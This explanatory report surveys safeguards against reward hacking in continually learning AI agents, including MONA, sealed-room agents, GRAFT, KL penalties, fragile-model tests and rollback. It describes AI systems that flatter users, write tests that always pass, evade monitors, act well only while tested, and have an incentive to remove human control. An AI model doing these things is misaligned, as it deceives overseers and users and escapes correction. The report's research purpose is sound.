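This problem seems more likely in an office, where a manager who has used the assistant for a year may know from experience that warm, flattering drafts get good ratings. If she approves whatever she expects to raise ratings, MONA will train the assistant to flatter. The company should therefore ask her whether a draft will be useful, not how people will rate it. This won't help much if a year of flattery has changed her idea of a useful draft.

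### Replications and further tests

There is little follow-up evidence. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reproduced the simplest version of the camera grid and checked the released data from its neural-network version. In those data, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the job properly in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the job properly in 99.9%. Heath did not rerun the neural-network training, so these figures are not an independent replication.

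His new experiments replaced the original approval, which came from a policy known to be good, with approval from two small programs. One estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour, the other estimated how likely it was to belong to cheating, and approval was the difference between the two estimates. The best agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat, the result doesn't show whether learned approval is safe.

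The MONA team also built an auction game in which two bidders could gain by taking turns to win cheaply. Ordinary training explored such deals but never settled on one, so there was no cheating for MONA to prevent. Lindner told Filan that the team had wanted to test MONA on realistic tasks but couldn't, partly because training language models over many steps was difficult at the time. He expected this training to be easier by 2025.

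### How long a step should be

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding test, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test case and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch than plans spread over many steps, if designers keep each step small enough to judge accurately. Lindner suggests judging an agent's approach after an hour of work instead of judging its result after a day.

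Designers can also count the immediate rewards from the next $M$ steps and add approval at the end. In the earlier example, the break-in earns more than honest work only after 125 steps, so any shorter horizon removes the incentive. That figure assumes the break-in takes 50 steps. If a more capable assistant needs only 5, the break-even point falls to 12.5 steps. The safe horizon therefore shrinks as the system improves, while customers would like to give the improved system longer jobs.

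Under MONA, the agent also keeps an incentive to influence its overseer's present judgement. An action can still affect later rewards, but those rewards don't count towards the objective for that action. Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of influence diagram as Everitt and colleagues to prove that the agent has an incentive to influence its immediate reward and its approval, but not any later reward. Lindner points out that a chatbot that learns from ratings of single replies is already close to MONA. GPT-4o became sycophantic under roughly that arrangement.

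As with decoupled approval, the effects of one-step flattery can still accumulate over months with the same users. MONA doesn't reward the assistant for making users more lenient, but more lenient users give its next flattering draft a higher score.

The limit must also apply to every other process that selects the assistant's behaviour. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, population-based training led myopic learners to give up immediate reward for more reward at later steps, and context swapping only partly prevented this. Similarly, a company that used MONA for every update but chose between checkpoints using a month of ratings would still select for behaviour that raises ratings later in the month.

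MONA also doesn't determine what goals a trained model has. In a forum post about *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that a model might have a long-term goal that training never rewarded, and might use a single step to commit its later selves to that goal. They don't think this is bound to happen, but the method doesn't rule it out.

### An agent in a sealed room

A different design lets an agent plan freely within an episode but gives it nothing to gain outside it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent whose computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the agent displays some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining steps earn 0.

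The agent chooses actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It could persuade the operator to leave the room and seize a data centre on its behalf, but the episode's rewards would be fixed by the time the operator left, so power over the outside world is useless to it. The room's door keeps the agent's effects on the outside world from reaching any reward it is trying to maximise, which an episode boundary that exists only in the training code does not do.

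The agent also has to believe this, which is harder to ensure. The computer stores each reward in memory, and somebody could change that memory later. The agent might believe that its true reward is whatever the memory eventually contains, and persuade the operator to have it altered. If nobody has ever altered the memory, this belief fits the agent's experience as well as the correct one, as with Cohen's box and camera.

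Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses $\ell$ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Tracking the room alone should take less memory than tracking the room and the world outside, so a small $\beta$ favours models in which the outside world stands still until the door opens.

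They call a model *benign* if the rewards it predicts don't depend on anything the agent causes outside the room during that episode. Their theorem says that

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big(\text{from some episode onwards, the agent's chosen model is always benign}\big) = 1$$

It rests on three assumptions.

- The agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the true policy of a human mentor, who sometimes chooses actions for the agent so that it can learn.
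- Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The assumption about hypotheses makes the agent impossible to build as described, since it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. The assumption about memory is plausible but hard to check. Cohen and colleagues found that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments, but this is only loosely related to the assumption. The theorem also gives no date by which the agent becomes safe, though Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

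The operator inside the room has no such protection. The agent gains from a convincing answer whether or not the answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people who discovered a mistake could return with a larger team and ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal. This is reassuring for a research question, but less so for advice that people act on before discovering the mistake. The agent might also threaten the operator with harm outside the room. Cohen and colleagues reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing.

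An office assistant can't work in a sealed room, since its job is to send emails and book meetings. A company could imitate part of the design by holding each day's emails until that day's ratings were final. The ratings couldn't reflect anything the emails caused, but clients would wait a day for every reply.

### The cost of a short horizon

Limiting the horizon also discards useful evidence. Suppose a clause in one of the assistant's contracts causes a dispute six months later. With ordinary long-horizon training, the assistant could, in principle, learn from the dispute. Under MONA, it learns to avoid the clause only if an overseer can foresee the problem. Overseers can study past disputes to make better forecasts, but if they merely learn which kinds of draft tend to precede good results, they may bring back the outcome signal that MONA was meant to exclude.

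Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss with Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move looked like a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example is too pessimistic, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He says some openings discovered by AI make sense to people only after about ten more moves, in a game that typically lasts 200. He suggests training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur.

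There is some theoretical reason to expect a MONA agent to do better than the expert whose approval trains it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the return the expert would expect after taking over from the next state, a perfectly trained agent gets at least as high a return as the expert. At every step it picks the action that would leave the expert best placed, and the expert may not have thought of that action. Lindner similarly says that in research he can often recognise a good proposal that he wouldn't have come up with himself.

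However, an assistant trained with MONA will usually score lower on whatever the company measures, because MONA doesn't maximise the total. Unless the company has a separate measure it trusts more, the safer assistant will look like the worse product. Expert approval is also expensive, and probably costs more than any computing it saves. Unlike MONA, methods such as *No Reset* deliberately spread credit across several tasks.

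MONA's designers didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still find and fix reward hacks one at a time. When a commenter on the forum post by Farquhar and colleagues asked why companies weren't already using it, Shah declined to speculate about companies but said that there was little serious reward hacking at the time. That reason no longer holds. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that often cheat, exploit the tests that check their work and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. But MONA would help only with cheating that takes more than one step to set up.

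### Restricting long-term planners by law

If companies have commercial reasons to prefer long horizons, governments could set limits instead. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024, *Science*) proposes that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, meaning agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. It also calls for mandatory reporting and strict government control of the resources needed to build such agents.

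They argue that an agent that maximises reward has a strong incentive to remove people from the process if those people may at some point withhold its reward. They don't expect tests to reveal this incentive in a sufficiently capable agent, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, and a test that gave it a real opportunity to escape control would itself be dangerous.

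It can be difficult to decide which systems count as long-term planners. A regulator could read the discount factor in the training code, but the code wouldn't reveal whether a company chooses checkpoints by their monthly results. A model trained on short episodes might also develop a long-term goal, as the coin collector does in Carlsmith's example.

*AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes a different criterion, how much an agent acts without human involvement. Autonomy is easier to observe from outside, but this criterion would cover different systems. An assistant that works alone for a week might have been trained only on approval of single steps, while a news recommender that makes one small choice at a time might have been trained to maximise clicks over a year. The criterion based on planning would cover a sufficiently capable version of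 the recommender and might exempt the assistant, while the one based on autonomy would tend to do the reverse.

People also disagree about the premise. If Turner is right that reinforcement learning usually doesn't produce agents that want reward, a ban would block useful systems to prevent something unlikely. Tests may also be more informative than the proposal assumes, since Højmark and colleagues detected o3's growing tendency to follow its grader. But o3 sometimes stated in its written reasoning that it was trying to satisfy the grader, and an agent that planned far better than its testers might not disclose this.

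A ban would mean giving up long, unsupervised jobs, which are among the most valuable things an AI agent can do. Any country that didn't adopt it would gain an advantage, at least until something went wrong. The proposal limits this loss by applying only above some level of capability, but regulators would have to set that level before anyone had safely tested an agent that exceeded it.

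## Safeguards in the update process

Even where the law allows long-term planners, a company doesn't have to let feedback change its product directly. It can put six stages between collecting ratings and releasing a new version, each of which deals with different kinds of manipulation.

| Stage | What it can deal with | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the feedback | Deleted or altered ratings, and cheating visible in a single conversation | Flattery that looks like ordinary politeness |
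| Update the weights | Hacks related to those a monitor recognises | Behaviour unlike anything the monitor flags |
| Test the result | Bad behaviour that the test questions trigger | Behaviour reserved for certain users, or that appears only after another update |
| Release to a few users | Hacks that users dislike | Hacks that users enjoy |
| Watch | Slow changes in the assistant or its ratings | Changes in anything nobody measures |
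| Roll back | Harmful changes to the weights | Changes in the users |

### Filtering the feedback

Tampering with the records is the easiest kind of manipulation to catch at this stage. If the ratings program also sends each rating to a second log that the office assistant can't reach, a deleted thumbs-down shows up as a mismatch between the logs. A filter can also remove conversations with obvious cheating, such as an entry of "receipt seen" on a claim without a receipt. The filter is much less effective against flattery that builds up over months, because no single conversation looks wrong.

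The filter can use the model's internal activity instead of its text. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear signal inside models that accompanies reward hacking, and describes detecting it in real time with probes, which are small programs that read a network's internal activity.

Continual learning makes filtering harder in one respect. When a customer uploads a whole dataset to retrain a model, the developer can inspect it all at once. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that someone could feed harmful examples to a continual learner one at a time, which is harder to detect. But if the system stores what it learns as text, a filter can check that text as well as the incoming examples.

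### Why penalties teach undetected hacks

A company can discard or penalise the examples its monitor flags. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how both choices can backfire.

In one experiment, a very small model answers questions such as what colour a banana is. A correct answer earns 1 point. A deliberate flaw in the reward adds 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". A monitor flags the last three but never "indeed".

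At first, "actually yellow" and "indeed yellow" both earn 1.1. Penalizing flagged answers leaves "indeed yellow" with the highest score, so the model learns to use "indeed" every time. Discarding flagged answers causes a similar problem because "indeed" still earns a reward in the remaining data. In both cases, the monitor no longer detects the problem.

Flagging "indeed" as well might help only until the model found another gap. Baum calls this a "cat-and-mouse game", in which even one loss for people may be unacceptable.

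### GRAFT

Ward and colleagues propose GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), which uses the monitor without putting it in the reward. GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two groups of new neurons, a *retain* adapter and a *forget* adapter. Both are active while the model attempts its tasks. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the forget adapter, and all other attempts update both. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

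If $g$ stands for the change that a set of attempts would normally make, the two updates are roughly

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{retain}} \propto g(\text{unflagged}) + g(\text{anchor}), \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{forget}} \propto g(\text{unflagged}) + 2\,g(\text{flagged})$$

The anchor attempts come from a separate set of tasks, ideally ones with no way to cheat. The model attempts these tasks with only the retain adapter active, so that it also learns to work without the other adapter. The monitor never lowers a reward, so the model gains no reward by evading it.

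The main test used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once, and return a program that checked the answer. It could cheat by writing a check that always passed, removing the rule to use each number once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only checks that always passed.

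With no safeguard, the model learned to write such checks on most attempts. With a penalty, it completely stopped writing them but removed the rule about the numbers on about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded the model was honest. With GRAFT, the model cheated in the detectable way on up to 38% of attempts during training, but cheating of every kind fell almost to zero once the forget adapter was removed. In a version where cheating was impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

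In the puzzle, this worked against cheating that the monitor never saw partly because the undetected cheats never spread. The model was already earning full reward from the detectable cheat, so it had little to gain by finding another. In some of the smaller experiments, undetected cheating did continue throughout training, and deleting the forget adapter still reduced it. The forget adapter may have learned something general about cheating, but Ward and colleagues say their evidence for this is weak.

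They also trained Qwen3-32B to imitate recorded coding work, half of which involved cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating examples were labeled. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT version never did. The untrained model cheated on about 30%, as did a version trained on perfectly filtered data. Without those instructions, the cheating rate was below about 5% for nearly all methods, so that test did not show which worked better. Each method had only one training run.

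GRAFT and the evidence for it have considerable limits. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the monitors were simple rules with known gaps, the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and each task took a single turn. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks on which penalties fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. GRAFT often taught the intended task less well than a penalty did. If the model cheats on every attempt, it has no honest attempts to learn from, and some useful skills may end up in the adapter that the developer deletes. GRAFT also needs labels from a monitor. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tested a version without labelled examples, which suppressed only about 63% of the hacking.

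The reinforcement learning version would be hard to use in a product that learns from its users. The training attempts come from the model with both adapters active, which cheats, and a company wouldn't want its customers to use that model. The company could instead train on recorded work, as in the Qwen3-32B experiment, but nobody appears to have tried this repeatedly on a product's own records.

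### Staying close to a trusted model

Developers can also limit how far an update moves the model, whatever the feedback rewards. The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence*, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_0$ the trusted one. The divergence is zero if the two behave identically, and large if the new policy often does things that the trusted one almost never does. Developers subtract $\beta$ times this quantity from the reward, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the new policy closer to the trusted one. They commonly use this method in ordinary training, such as when they train chatbots on human feedback.

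According to a derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), the best policy under this penalty multiplies the trusted model's probability for each response by $e^{R/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the trusted model flatters in 1% of its responses, and flattery earns 2 extra points of reward. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of flattery are multiplied by about 7.4, which raises its probability to about 7%. With $\beta = 0.25$, the probability rises to about 97%.

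A continual learner needs a fixed reference version. If the company limits only each version's distance from the previous one, the odds of flattery can rise by a factor of 7.4 with every update. The probability of flattery could then rise from 1% to 7%, 36% and 80% over three updates, even though each update stays within the limit.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a fixed reference can fail. A company has no formula for the behaviour of the people it trusts, so it uses a model that imitates them as the reference. Suppose the company's staff never threaten anyone over a bad rating. A model trained on their emails might still give a threat a probability of one in 10,000, because the emails can't prove that staff never make threats. An assistant that made threats at that rate would be at zero distance from the model, even though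 its distance from the staff's actual behaviour would be infinite.

In a situation that no training example covers, a careful imitator has to allow for many actions that people would never take, especially if they are simple to describe. Reinforcement learning can then amplify whichever of these earns the most reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealised imitator, switching to a nearly reward-maximising policy after an unprecedented event adds little KL divergence if the event and the reward are simple to describe. This amount doesn't grow with how long the agent then keeps to the new policy. The break-even calculation for tampering is similar, because both involve a one-time loss at the start and a continuing gain.

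In one experiment, researchers trained an agent built on Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher, and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. A fixed penalty didn't work because the agent ignored it once it found a rewarding strategy, so the researchers set a strict KL budget, which limited how far the agent could diverge from the base model in each conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too, and the scoring program gave empty replies a fairly good score of 0.5. The first few silences used much of the budget, but after that the base model would also have predicted silence, so continuing used almost none. Another language model preferred the original teacher to the agent with the larger budget in 89% of comparisons.

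The theorem concerns a predictor that nobody can build, and the experiment produced an unhelpful teacher, which is not a catastrophe. The experiment also didn't confirm that reward-maximising behaviour is simple, which is part of the argument. But it does show that a limit on the average change per word can be misleading, since a long conversation averages one large change over many words. Cohen and colleagues would prefer a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the trusted people, and asks for help when too little probability remains. They couldn't test it because nobody knows how to compute it efficiently.

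*Catastrophic Goodhart* gives a different reason for doubt: a KL penalty doesn't protect against reward errors that are occasionally enormous. A policy can gain a lot by exploiting those errors very rarely, which barely increases its divergence. This problem matters less for thumbs-up ratings, which can't be wrong by more than a couple of points.

### Updates that people can bound and read

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls an update process *unbounded* if the system can drift arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. It recommends bounded updates that people can read. Oxford AIGI suggests re-evaluating a model when it drifts past a set bound, and separating the stable parts that hold the safety behaviour from the parts that keep learning. It describes these ideas as undeveloped.

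Researchers have begun to test ways of checking updates that are written as readable text. In *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) used a program to classify edits to the text files that tell agents how to do particular jobs. It correctly identified whether an edit made an agent more or less likely to seek sensitive data for 62 of 68 edits. This is encouraging for a check that needs few resources, but it covers only one trait and requires labelled examples of that trait. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports cases resembling reward hacking in agents that were learning through text memory, which is a problem such checks could look for.

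A company could also use *character training* to repeatedly reinforce the character it wants the model to have. *A list of research directions in character training* describes one version, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model that is given a written set of values. The model then trains on its own reflections about those values and on conversations about them with a copy of itself. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes doing a small amount of character training each day before releasing the updated model, in a cycle like Cursor's. Nobody appears to have tested whether this would keep a continually learning model's character stable.

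*Character trained models can struggle to generalise* provides some evidence about single rounds of character training. It reports how well a program could recognise which of ten trained personalities had written a text. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the program scored 0.86–0.94 for chat replies but only 0.29–0.55 for emails the same models wrote as agents. This result is discouraging for an office assistant that writes emails all day.

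### What a test can't guarantee

After the update, the company tests the new version. Most of these tests are *black-box*, meaning they examine only the model's answers. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) study what a black-box test can establish about a model that will change again.

They start from a set $\mathcal{O}$ of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a question $x$ and an answer $y$. A model with weights $\theta$ is aligned if it never gives a forbidden answer. One update on a dataset $\mathcal{V}$ changes the weights to

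$$\theta_+ = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; \mathcal{V})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training error and $\alpha$ the size of the step. The model is *robust* if it stays aligned after this update for every step size. Bakman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, alignment before an update doesn't imply robustness. No black-box test can establish robustness either, even with unlimited questions.

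Networks with different weights can produce identical answers but respond differently to training. For example, a network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$ returns the input unchanged whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so testing its answers cannot distinguish the two versions. One training update toward a slightly smaller output then reduces each weight in proportion to the *other* weight, here by 0.01 times its value.

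| | Weights before | Weights after | Output for an input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced version | 1 and 1 | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Unbalanced version | 10 and 0.1 | 9.999 and 0 | 0 |

The same training update barely affects one version and wipes out the other. Bakman and colleagues show that someone can arrange the weights of a large network so that a harmless update makes it produce a chosen forbidden answer. More of these answers can be hidden in a network with more parameters.

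They then built fragile versions of two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The training rewarded good answers from the current weights and bad answers from the weights the model would have after one update on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. The table gives the results for Llama.

| | Fragile model before the update | Fragile model after it | Ordinary model after it |
|---|---|---|---|
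| Safe responses to a set of harmful requests | 95% | 9% | 97% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 55% | 6% | 58% |
| Leakage of private facts (0 to 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model's trivia scores fell because the researchers had trained it to give deliberately false answers after the update. Other examples from the same dataset triggered the same changes, and a different set of instructions usually did too, but school maths problems had little effect. The method also failed when the researchers made the step ten times smaller.

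Bakman and colleagues deliberately made these models fragile, and they don't claim that ordinary training has the same effect. The ordinary models hardly changed after one update, which is somewhat reassuring. Still, the result shows that a clean test before deployment doesn't guarantee that later versions would also pass, because it is evidence only about the version that the company tested.

Both fragile models failed ordinary tests badly after the update, so testing every release would have exposed them. Cursor's practice of testing each version before release is therefore much safer than letting weights change between tests. A company could also get a warning one step earlier by updating a copy of the model on typical feedback and testing the copy. Neither precaution finds behaviour that the test questions don't trigger, such as bad advice given only to gullible users.

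Testing a continual learner also poses practical problems. An assistant may have months of memories, and developers can't easily invent a realistic substitute in which each note follows from earlier events. Oxford AIGI warns that a model that learns during its evaluations may learn to pass them instead of becoming safer. Developers should test a copy of the model and discard whatever the copy learns.

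### Feedback that training never uses

A company can reserve some feedback for checking the assistant and never train on it. In the puzzle experiment, Ward and colleagues found the cheats that the monitor missed because they judged each answer with a separate program that played no part in the reward. Hochberg's simulations used a second monitor in the same way. Held-out checks have worked in experiments where a program could determine what counted as cheating, but no published study appears to have tested them on a product that learns from the same people for months.

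For the office assistant, the reserved feedback should come from people whose standards the assistant hasn't influenced. Outside reviewers could judge a sample of drafts, or an auditor could look at contracts six months later. If the company instead reserved ratings from its regular users, it would detect a broken training program but not flattery, because those users have become more lenient too.

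Held-out feedback also becomes less reliable if the company keeps using it to choose between versions. Suppose every candidate cheats, and the check misses a cheating candidate 5% of the time. If the company keeps retraining until one passes, there is a 64% chance that it will release a cheating version within 20 attempts. At one attempt every five hours, 20 attempts take about four days. After a failure, the company should look for the cause before it tries again.

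### Releasing and watching

Companies often give a new version of a model to some of their users and compare the results. *How we teach AI models* describes engineers who talk at length with an unfinished model and note its quirks. They then compare versions in use by which one users prefer and whether users get better outcomes. The GPT-4o update showed that such a trial can miss a hack that users like.

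To find out whether users have changed, the company could keep a randomly chosen group on a frozen version from the start. The choice should be random because satisfied users are the ones who stay. After six months, the company could show both groups the same unsigned drafts. If users of the learning version rate them differently, the learning has probably affected their standards.

A monitor of a model's internal activity may stay valid through more updates than the model's test results do. Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, prepared a monitor on an early checkpoint of a coding model without using any examples of the model hacking. Reinforcement learning then made hacking more common, and the unchanged monitor detected it in a later checkpoint. How many updates such a monitor would remain reliable for is an open question. Qu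 also used the same internal measurements to guide training, which reduced hacking in the experiment. A company that did this would want a separate monitor that was not used in training.

Oxford AIGI hopes developers will eventually be able to check, after each batch of updates, whether the parts of a network that produce refusals are still intact. This might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes. The tools for tracking these parts through continual training are not yet mature.

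### Rolling back

If the model starts behaving badly, the company can restore an earlier checkpoint, provided it has kept one and knows how far back to go. At one release every five hours, six months of learning produces nearly 900 versions. If the bad behaviour persisted once it appeared, and a test can now detect it, the company can find the first bad version in about ten tests by halving the range each time. Behaviour that grew gradually has no clear starting point, so a log of what the model learned in each update would be more useful.

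After restoring the weights, developers also need to remove any record of the shortcut from the assistant's notes and delete any ratings from the bad period that remain in the training data. Otherwise, the next update could teach the same behaviour again.

Restoring an earlier version of the assistant also doesn't undo its effects on users. Suppose a year of flattery has made them dislike plain drafts, and the company restores the version from before the flattery began. Users will rate that version lower than they used to, and if the company trains on those ratings, the assistant will start learning to flatter again.
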